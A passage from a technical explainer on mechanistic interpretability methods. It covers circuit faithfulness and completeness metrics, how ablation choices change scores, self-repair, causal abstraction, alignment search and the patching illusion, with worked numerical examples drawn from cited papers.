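The completeness formula can still miss such duplication. Suppose component S sends a signal to both A and B, and either A or B can then produce the answer. A researcher proposes a circuit of S and A. S and A alone reproduce the behaviour perfectly, for a score of 1. Removing both gives a score of 0, because B gets no signal without S. Both scores are perfect even though the proposed circuit omits B.

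The original definition by Wang and colleagues detects this because it requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. Formally, |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. If K is A in the example, the circuit is left with only S and fails, while the model still has S and B and succeeds. The formula that Arora and colleagues use covers only the case where K is the whole circuit.

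A circuit of 26 heads has over 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. When they removed random subsets, or one whole class of heads at a time, from both the circuit and the model, the two logit differences stayed close. The circuit failed the completeness test when they instead built the removed set one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. They found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no clear interpretation.

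Minimality is the requirement that every component of the circuit matters. For each component v, there must be some K such that removing v makes a large difference once K is already gone:

|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large

The definition allows a set K of other components to be removed first because components can duplicate each other's work. If A and B do the same job, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing it after B destroys the behaviour. Every head in the indirect object circuit had some effect by this measure, but for some heads the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference. An effect that small is not a demanding standard when researchers can choose a different K for each head.

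A worse circuit can also score better on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the negative and backup name movers. The simpler circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their own circuit's differed by 0.46. Leaving out real parts of the mechanism improved the score, probably in part because the negative name movers lower the logit difference. The sampled completeness tests showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the harder search for K found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

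### How averages mislead

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are +4 and +1, and the circuit's are +6 and −1. The circuit's errors of +2 and −2 cancel, so both average 2.5 and faithfulness is exactly 1. But on the second prompt, the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a very different score of 25%, because the circuit gets 150% on the first prompt and −100% on the second. This isn't very informative either. The average absolute error (2) and the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model prefer the same answer (one half) are more useful.

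Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this problem in the indirect object circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied widely around the average, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores can be this high when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. Wang and colleagues had divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, and averaging the per-prompt percentages instead gave a substantially higher score. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting worst cases too.

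### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any faithfulness score, apart from the measure of performance itself:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate whole nodes, single edges or complete paths from input to output
- what to put in place of an activation
- at which token positions to do it
- whether to destroy the signal on a normal prompt or restore it on an altered one
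- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

These choices changed the indirect object circuit's score considerably. The original 87% came from replacing the activations of nodes at specific token positions with averages. Ablating edges gave much higher scores. Resampling, which uses activations from a single other prompt, gave lower scores than using averages, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at all token positions also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which ablated edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

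Different ways of replacing the activations outside a circuit remove different information. Setting an activation to zero removes everything in it. Replacing it with an average over a set of prompts removes only what varies across those prompts. If every prompt in the set is an addition, the average still contains the information that the model should add, and the circuit only has to supply the particular sum. With zeros, the circuit must also include whatever detects the plus sign. Neither replacement is right in general, since they test claims about different tasks.

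Miller and colleagues showed that whether an edge belongs in a circuit can depend on whether researchers zero or resample it. They used tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the true algorithm was known. One of these models calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the model matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the edge destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the edge's value with its value on another input, which carries the same information, so the edge can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three discovery algorithms, all based on resampling, against a "true" circuit defined by zeroing, and the algorithms seemed to fail. When the true circuit was defined by resampling instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

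The direction of the test also matters. Researchers can run a normal prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt, so that the answer can reach the output only through the circuit. Alternatively, they can run the altered prompt and restore the circuit's normal activations. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored signal can then also travel along edges outside the circuit. This second test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look sufficient.

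The faithfulness score that researchers accept affects how large a circuit seems to be, and can change which of two models seems to have the simpler circuit. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, ranked the 32,491 edges of a further-trained GPT-2 small by their estimated importance for the indirect object task. The top 1,000 edges were enough for 85% faithfulness, but 90% took 4,000 and 95% took 16,000, about half of the graph. A second copy, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its inputs, needed only 1,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. At 70%, however, the first copy needed about half as many edges as the second.

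Percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable. Elimadi's baseline is a run with the two names swapped, where the model should favour the wrong answer. Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the normal prompt and −4 on the swapped one. A circuit with no preference between the names scores [0 − (−4)] / [4 − (−4)] = 50%. A score of 85% corresponds to a logit difference of 2.8, which is 70% of the full model's.

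Newer software is designed to show these dependencies. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery algorithms. Their library, CircuitKIT, reports six diagnostics and matched baselines instead of a single score, and saves each circuit with a record of how it was discovered. Researchers are then less likely to choose a flattering number by accident, but they still have to decide which ablation fits their claim.

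### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while others had attended equally to both names or mostly to John. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they didn't test this.

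Because of self-repair, a component can contribute a lot to an output without being necessary for it. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and later heads add an extra 1.8 when it is missing. Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. If researchers hold the later heads at their original activations during the ablation, they measure the full 2.0. Both numbers are correct. The 2.0 is the head's direct contribution on this run, and the 0.2 is the drop that remains after the later heads compensate. A small effect under ablation therefore doesn't show that a component contributed little.

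To find out whether a component is replaceable, researchers have to ablate it together with its possible substitutes. Elimadi uses conditional co-ablation in this way to find components that look weak only because others can stand in for them. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and an ablation that removes too much can break the model for unrelated reasons.

It is also unclear whether backups belong in the circuit. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage, so the circuit has to include the backups. Someone who only wants to know which components produce the answer in an undamaged model could reasonably leave out any backups that contribute little to it.

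### Comparing a circuit with chance

Removing enough components will eventually damage any behaviour, so the effect of ablating a circuit means little without a comparison. A common comparison is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. These should come from the same layers as the circuit, since heads in different layers can affect the output very differently.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used this comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open language model. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and they measured how a logit difference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs went from 50 to 150. When all the Bs came first, ablating a single head removed 91% of this change, while ablating random heads from the same layer removed 2% on average. When all the Cs came first, ablating a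 set of 12 heads removed 66%, against 4% for random sets. Both results are far better than chance, which shows that the selected heads are relevant. But a circuit can pass this test while missing much of the effect, as the set of 12 heads missed about a third.

Li and colleagues also cite Shi and colleagues (2024), who developed hypothesis tests for three properties of a circuit. Roughly, these are preservation (the circuit performs as well as the full model), localisation (removing the circuit removes the behaviour) and minimality (the circuit has no redundant parts).

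One null hypothesis is that a circuit is no more faithful than a random subgraph of the same size. If this is true and a researcher draws 99 random subgraphs, the circuit has a 1 in 100 chance of beating them all. Testing whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour needs more care, because the researcher hopes to find no difference between the two. Such a test may fail to detect a real difference if it uses few prompts, and may reject a circuit over a difference too small to matter if it uses very many. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference along with the test result.

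### When a circuit outperforms the model

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. A typical prompt lists sentences, each followed by a label such as "foo" or "bar", and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 1,152 attention heads. On their account, some heads store at each label the kind of sentence it follows, and others, which they call readers, look up the labels that match the new sentence.

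The test replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit, but only at the last position in the prompt. The earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model looks up the stored labels, not how it stores them.

Their first attempts show how much the choice of replacement activations matters. When they used average activations from ordinary text, the circuit performed badly, but no worse than a random set of heads or no heads at all. The replacement had disrupted the model so much that the test couldn't distinguish between them. In another version, they took replacements from the next prompt in their dataset, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the supposedly ablated heads still carried useful information about the answer. With these replacements, a set of 79 heads seemed to beat the full model's margin by 0.49, but with properly matched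 prompts it fell short by 0.28.

The table gives the margins with matched replacements from single prompts, calculated from the changes that Gao and Gao report.

| Heads running normally at the last position | Labels like "foo" and "bar" | Rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Circuit of 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of similar size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
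| Circuit of 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for the 79 heads as about 60% of the margin. As a plain share of the full model's margin, the result is 49% for the first kind of label and 59% for the second. The normalised formula, with no heads as the baseline, gives 59% for the first and 51% for the second, so which kind of label the circuit handles better depends on the score.

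The circuit of 189 heads has a margin more than twice the full model's because many of the remaining heads lower the margin on balance. Gao and Gao call such heads brakes. Their circuit includes some brakes but leaves out many weaker ones. One group of 24 brakes writes against the most recent label, offsetting the readers' tendency to favour it. Removing that group raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for removing random heads.

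The result shows that these heads are enough to produce the right answer, given normal activity at earlier positions. Gao and Gao take it to show that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, but a circuit is supposed to reproduce what the model does, and the larger circuit does this less well than the smaller one. The 79 heads miss the model's margin by 0.28 and 0.47, while the 189 heads miss it by 0.89 and 1.26. Li and colleagues use a recovery score that handles this better, because it penalises overshooting as well as falling short. Scored the same way against the no-heads baseline, the smaller circuit gets 0.59 on the first kind of label and the larger one gets −0.29.

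This matters most when the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 702 to 327+475. A subgraph that answers 802 has a better logit difference for the correct answer than the model does, but it can't explain why the model outputs 702. A score above 1 is evidence that the circuit leaves out something that normally suppresses the answer, or that the ablation adds something that normally isn't there.

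Gao and Gao say that their circuit isn't minimal in the sense of needing every head. Removing the most important single reader lowered the margin by 0.09, but removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Twenty heads that each contribute about 0.04 would produce the larger drop without any self-repair. Gao and Gao didn't run the weaker minimality test that Wang and colleagues proposed, in which a head counts if it matters after others are removed. It is a separate question whether a quite different set of heads could pass the same tests.

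### Attribution graphs

The methods so far search for a circuit in the model itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which they have used to study addition and factual recall. This method starts from a substitute model in which transcoders replace the MLPs, with error terms added for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The researchers then fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on one particular prompt. This makes the effect of one feature on a later one linear, so they can calculate it directly and keep only the largest contributions in the graph.

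The graph describes the substitute's computation on that prompt. The substitute can reach the same output as the original model by different steps, and the error terms mark what the features leave unexplained. To draw a conclusion about the original model, researchers have to intervene on it and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

Arora and colleagues use a related method that separates selecting neurons from testing them. They work with the model's own MLP neurons, so they need no transcoders, and use a linear approximation only to estimate how much each neuron matters. They then test the selected neurons in the original model by replacing the other neurons' activations with their averages. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between verb forms such as "are" and "is" after phrases like "The parents". About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness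 on prompts not used to select them.

The test in the original model is needed because the linear approximation can fail when an intervention is large. The MLPs in Llama use the function x · σ(x), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. Arora and colleagues' approximation keeps σ(x) fixed at its value on the prompt. If x is 2, σ(x) is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If an intervention changes x to −2, the approximation predicts −1.76, but the true output is −0.24.

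A more serious consequence of holding attention fixed is that the graph can't show why a head attends to a position, only what the head copies from it. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention would trace "Mary" to the output but omit how the repetition of "John" led the name movers to attend to "Mary".

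## Testing whether a circuit runs a particular algorithm

A circuit that adds three-digit numbers can pass the tests of faithfulness and completeness whether it adds column by column or looks up stored results. To show that it runs column addition, a researcher has to match its internal states to the steps of column addition, then check that changing a state alters the answer the way changing the corresponding step would. Causal abstraction gives precise conditions for this match.

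### Intervening and translating

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are activations and whose rules come from the weights. The algorithm a researcher proposes is also a causal model, with far fewer variables.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with the two-pairs task described earlier, in which the pairs count as alike if both match or both differ. Written as a causal model, their algorithm has four inputs, A1 to A4, which are each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

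B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

To compare this algorithm with a network, a researcher needs a translation, τ, from activations to variables. In the simplest case, τ assigns a separate group of activations to each variable and gives a rule for reading the variable's value from its group. Some activations may belong to no group. This translation also determines a second one, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For example, overwriting the activations in B1's group with values that τ translates to 0 corresponds to setting B1 to 0 in the algorithm.

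The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the translation covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm with it. The two resulting states must be the same. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also agree on ordinary inputs. The other interventions can detect a network that stores the value of B1 but never uses it, because overwriting that value would not change the network's answer.

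### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues give a network with hand-picked weights that meets this condition. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. Every neuron applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

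At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, and their sum is the size of the gap between x1 and x2. Call this gap a, and call the gap between x3 and x4 b. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron combines these four numbers with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The translation sets B1 to 1 if h1 = h2, B2 to 1 if h3 = h4, and C to 1 if y is zero. It doesn't use the second hidden layer.

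With binary inputs, each gap is 0 or 1. If both pairs match, y is 0. If only one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither matches, the sum inside the ReLU is 0 − 1.98, so y is 0. The network therefore gives the right answer on all 16 inputs.

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so h1 is 1, the other three neurons are 0, and y is 0.01. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), h1 and h2 are both 0. Patching those two values into the first run makes all four neurons 0, so y becomes 0 and C becomes 1. In the algorithm, the same patch sets B1 to 1, and since B2 is already 1, C becomes 1 there too.

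Every other patch of this kind also works. The rest of the network depends on h1 and h2 only through their sum, and on h3 and h4 only through theirs. Patching between binary inputs can only produce the four combinations of gaps that the network already handles correctly.

This is no longer true if the inputs can be any real numbers. When both pairs differ and a is the larger gap, the output is ReLU(0.01a − 1.99b). It should be zero, but it is positive whenever a is more than 199 times b. For example, the input (200, 0, 1, 0) gives y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which wrongly classifies two mismatched pairs as unalike. If the four inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, this error occurs about 0.67% of the time, and a test on 100 such inputs has a roughly even chance of missing it.

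A patch can expose the problem even when the network answers correctly on both inputs. The network is right about (0, 0, 1, 0) and (200, 0, 0, 0), since each contains one match and one mismatch. But copying h1 and h2 from the second run into the first combines a gap of 200 with a gap of 1. With two mismatches, the algorithm gives C = 1, while the network gives C = 0.

The translation can also disagree with the network on activations that no input produces. If a researcher sets h1 and h2 both to 1, the translation classifies the pair as a match because the two values are equal, but the rest of the network receives a gap of 2, as if the pair were mismatched.

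The claim "this network implements the algorithm" is true for binary inputs and the activations they produce, but false for real-valued inputs. Geiger and colleagues' algorithm takes only binary inputs, and their definition allows a translation to be undefined for some values, so their claim is naturally read as limited in this way. An implementation claim is incomplete unless it states its domain, because its truth can depend on the domain.

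### Accuracy, search and scrubbing

Researchers can't check every intervention on a large network, and trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so they use a score called interchange intervention accuracy. For each test, they choose a base input and a source input. They copy the activations assigned to one of the algorithm's variables from the network's source run into its base run. They then run the algorithm on the base input, with that variable set to the value it takes on the source input. The score is the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

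A score needs a baseline because a neuron that affects nothing can still pass some tests. Suppose a network solves the two-pairs task, and a researcher assigns B1 to such a neuron. If B1 has the same value on the base and source inputs in half the tests, the algorithm's answer shouldn't change in those tests. The network's answer doesn't change either, so the neuron scores 50%. Tests in which the algorithm's answer changes are more informative, because this neuron would fail them.

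Trained networks also seldom give each variable its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds B1 + B2 and another holds B1 − B2. Overwriting either neuron disturbs both variables. But the sum of the two neurons depends only on B1 and their difference only on B2, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the variables. Geiger and colleagues report a similar case in a network trained on the two-pairs task. They found no grouping of individual neurons that matched the algorithm, but they did find a match after rotating the axes.

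Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by training. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. The method rotates the layer's activations on the base and source inputs, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's answer, while the network's weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs not used in training.

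This lets researchers test hypotheses about networks whose individual neurons have no clear meaning. It also means the search optimises for the result that would confirm the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others proposed in 2022, mainly tests changes that should make no difference. If h1 and h2 matter only for whether the first pair matches, a researcher should be able to replace their values with those from any other input where the answer is the same, without changing the output. The researcher makes many such replacements at once and measures how well the network still performs. In the small network, replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) has no effect, as the hypothesis requires. With real-valued inputs, however, a gap of 1 and a gap of 200 both count as a mismatch, and swapping them can change the output.

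Causal scrubbing is a poor test of hypotheses that draw too many distinctions. If someone claims that a component stores the entire input, the only permitted replacement for the component's value is that same value, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes.

### A network that implements every algorithm for its task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search may use any invertible function in place of a rotation. They proved that a network then implements every algorithm that solves its task, given these assumptions:

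- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- For each layer and each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations leads to that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
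- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, including runs that were themselves patched. Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable. They prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the condition about different inputs, if one ignores rounding. The condition about outputs can fail in theory, but they cite work suggesting that language models can produce all their tokens in practice.

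The proof builds the translation one layer at a time. For activations that occur on normal inputs, it uses a function that makes each coordinate a unique label for the whole activation. This is possible because there are only countably many such activations but uncountably many real numbers. Anyone with the coordinate for B1 can therefore look up which input produced it and compute B1 from that input.

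When a researcher copies this coordinate from another run, the result is a mixture of labels that no normal input produces. The translation back to activations can map this mixture to any activation. The proof maps it to one from which the rest of the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The assumption about outputs guarantees that such an activation exists.

Suppose a model has memorised its sums, and a researcher wants to show that it carries digits. In column addition, 327+465 has no carry into the hundreds, but 327+475 does. Moving that carry into the first sum should change the answer from 792 to 892. The translation maps this mixture of coordinates from the two sums to an activation that makes the model output 892, and it does the same for every other mixture, giving whatever answer column addition predicts. Every patch therefore succeeds, even though the translation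 performs the column addition rather than the model.

Geiger and colleagues trace a similar problem in philosophy to Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that a loose enough notion of implementation lets physical systems implement computations trivially. David Chalmers replied that each part of a computation must correspond to its own part of the system, with matching causal relations. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if any invertible function may define the parts.

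Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such translations can be learned. They trained small networks on the two-pairs task, with each object represented by four numbers, and the networks got over 99% right. With rotations, the accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, but with a flexible non-linear function it was close to perfect in every layer. So the apparent finding that the variables are in the earlier layers depended on the kind of translation. The most flexible functions also scored above 80% on networks with random, untrained weights.

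They then used the indirect object task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task. Non-linear translations nonetheless matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the algorithm already matched it nearly perfectly before training.

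An untrained model doesn't implement an algorithm for a task it can't do. Patching an input with its own activations changes nothing, so the model still gives its original wrong answer. To implement the algorithm, a model must also give the right answers without patching, and it can have high interchange accuracy without doing so. The theorem doesn't apply to these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The experiments matter more in practice, because they show that a powerful enough search can supply the computation itself.

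### Restricting the translation

One way to avoid this result is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Each attention head and MLP in a transformer first multiplies the normalised residual stream by a matrix, so the next component can easily use information stored along a direction. Sutter and colleagues found that the linear score rose with the 410-million-parameter model's performance on the task, while the most flexible function's score was high throughout training.

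A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows what the restriction can exclude. It computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and D2, the final answer, directly from all four inputs. It outputs D2 without using D1. One can still translate it into the earlier algorithm by defining B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose both pairs match, so D1, D2, B1 and B2 are all 1. Changing B1 to 0 should change the answer to 0. Translating this change back into the circuit's own variables means setting D1 to 0. D2 must also become 0, because B2 is still 1, which requires D1 and D2 to be equal. So the patch writes the predicted answer directly into D2, and the circuit copies it to the output. No linear translation can do this for all combinations of inputs. Restricting translations to linear ones therefore leads to the intuitively right conclusion that this circuit does not check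 the two pairs separately and then compare the results.

But some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. A search limited to rotations could miss a real algorithm in such a network. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown a non-linear encoding of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though some features in these models take up several dimensions. This supports trying linear translations first, but a low linear score doesn't prove that an algorithm is absent.

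Linear translations can also lead to the opposite error. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, some scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation had partly learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say their results lead them to favour linear representations, but that they can't justify this formally. They compare the problem to an old debate about probes, in which researchers never settled how complex a probe should be allowed to be.

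### Demanding generalisation

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the liberal definition. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a translation lets someone control the network in exactly the way the algorithm predicts. But they think many such claims lack explanatory value, because a contrived translation won't help anyone predict behaviour on new inputs or after more training.

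They also point out that the contrived translations can be hard to find. Sutter and colleagues had this difficulty with one of the algorithms they tested on the two-pairs task. That algorithm copies the first object and then does everything else in one step. Its score stayed near 50% whatever translation they used, and they suspect that their non-linear function wasn't powerful enough. The search succeeded easily for the other two algorithms and for the indirect object task, so difficulty alone does little to rule out contrived translations.

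Generalisation is a better test. When Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. A translation that had located a variable for the order of the names should have worked for new names too, provided the model handles them in the same way as the training names.

How much this test shows depends on the choice of new inputs. The near-perfect scores on untrained models also came from prompts that the search had not seen, but those prompts used familiar names, so an ordinary random split into training and test data did not expose the problem. The theorem also guarantees that a contrived translation exists that works perfectly on the whole countable set of inputs, even if no search would find it. Success on new inputs is therefore evidence only because the search had to find the translation from limited data.

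Even then, a sufficiently powerful search could learn a general method for solving the task and apply it to new inputs, using the network as little more than a record of the input. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights helps detect this. If the score is just as high, it is weak evidence of what the network learned.

### A linear direction that generalises and still misleads

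In the patching illusion, a patch creates a signal along a route that the model doesn't normally use, as in the earlier carry example. The illusion tests both replies because it can arise with a linear translation that also works on new inputs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with one input, x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Suppose x is 3 and a researcher patches in the value for an input of 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units also changes the output to 5, because the hidden units become (4, 1, 3) and 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

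In this network, patching from x′ into x along a unit vector v gives the output

x + (x′ − x)(v · w1)(v · w2)

where w1 = (1, 0, 1) holds the weights into the hidden units and w2 = (0, 2, 1) the weights out of them. Any v for which the last two factors multiply to 1 produces a perfect patch, and infinitely many do. Makelov and colleagues concede that calling one of these directions the real one is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. In a transformer, they argue, the distinction has more substance, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

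Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, where the S-inhibition heads send a signal about the names' positions to the name movers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for one direction in this MLP's neurons and, separately, one in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names in the first clause. Transferring the position signal should make the model favour the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

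| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

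A fall of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name. Patching the direction in the MLP removes nearly half of this preference, but patching the entire MLP, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens it.

This happened because the MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix reduces their activations to the 768 numbers that enter the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of activity therefore have no effect on the output. The direction found by the search combined an inert part, which distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, with an active part that barely distinguishes them. If the model used this direction, removing the inert part should make no difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. The same kind of removal changed little in the residual stream.

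The misleading direction was linear and worked on prompts with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so neither restricting translations to linear ones nor requiring success on new inputs would have excluded it. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also report a similar illusion in factual recall.

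Not everyone accepts that this is an illusion. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and others replied in 2024 that the effect may come from particular ways of evaluating patches, and that whether it is an illusion depends on how one defines causality. Makelov and colleagues describe an alternative reading, in which the MLP contains two directions that both carry the position signal and normally cancel each other out, but they consider it implausible that this happens in every MLP between two communicating components.

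Part of the disagreement is about what the patch was supposed to show. The experiment supports the claim that changing this direction steers the model. On either reading, though, the result for the whole MLP counts strongly against the claim that the model normally sends the position signal through this MLP. A researcher making the second claim should patch the entire component and repeat the patch without the inert part, as Makelov and colleagues did.

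### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs and doesn't directly check that the network's intermediate states match the algorithm's. They make the same criticism of causal scrubbing. Their alternative draws on abstract interpretation, a method for analysing computer programs by approximating what they do.

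They divide the network and its interpretation into the same number of steps. An abstraction function, α, translates the network's activations after each step into the interpretation's symbols. A concretisation function, γ, turns symbols back into activations. The interpretation must then satisfy four axioms, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution:

1. Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps, translating the network's activations gives the same symbols as running the interpretation from the start.
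2. Component equivalence: translating the activations before a step and running that one step of the interpretation gives the same symbols as translating the activations after it.
3. Prefix replaceability: running the interpretation up to some step, converting its symbols into activations, and letting the network finish gives the network's original output.
4. Component replaceability: the same holds when the interpretation replaces only one step of the network.

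The axioms about prefixes are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong 1% of the time, the whole chain could be wrong up to 10% of the time. With a hundred steps, that limit rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of modular addition gave evidence similar to what the single-component axioms require, but did not give the evidence required for prefixes.

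Researchers can estimate ε by counting violations on a sample of inputs. If they find none in 300 inputs, the 95% confidence interval still allows an error rate of up to about 1.2%. The estimate also depends on the input distribution. If the two-pairs network receives random real numbers between 0 and 1, its interpretation satisfies the axioms with ε = 0.01, because the network errs on only 0.67% of inputs. But random real numbers almost never match exactly, so both pairs almost always differ, which makes "alike" the right answer. An interpretation that always outputs "alike" would therefore satisfy the axioms equally well. Researchers need test inputs with plenty of matching pairs to tell the two interpretations apart.

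The axioms don't remove the problem of unrestricted translations either. Suppose again that different inputs always produce different activations. Then α can recover the input from the activations and compute what any proposed algorithm would have produced by that step. For each resulting set of symbols, γ can return the activations from some input that leads to the same symbols. If the algorithm gives the same final answers as the network, all four axioms hold without error, even if the network works differently. Palumbo and colleagues present the axioms as necessary conditions that may not be sufficient. α and γ are therefore part of the hypothesis, and a researcher has to state and justify them along with the algorithm.

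## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Researchers usually speak of "the" circuit for a task, which implies there is only one to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that common evaluations make the same assumption. Some benchmarks score a discovery method by how closely its circuit matches a known correct one. Others reward the smallest circuit that keeps the model's performance, as if shrinking a circuit always led to the same minimal circuit.

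Suppose a model has two circuits for three-digit addition that share few parts, and each gets the sums right on its own, but only one contains a head that passes carries between columns. A researcher who found that circuit would report that the model adds by passing carries. A researcher who found the other would deny it, and both could cite excellent faithfulness scores.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

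In statistics, a model is "identifiable" if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to interpretability, asking whether its standard tests determine a unique explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

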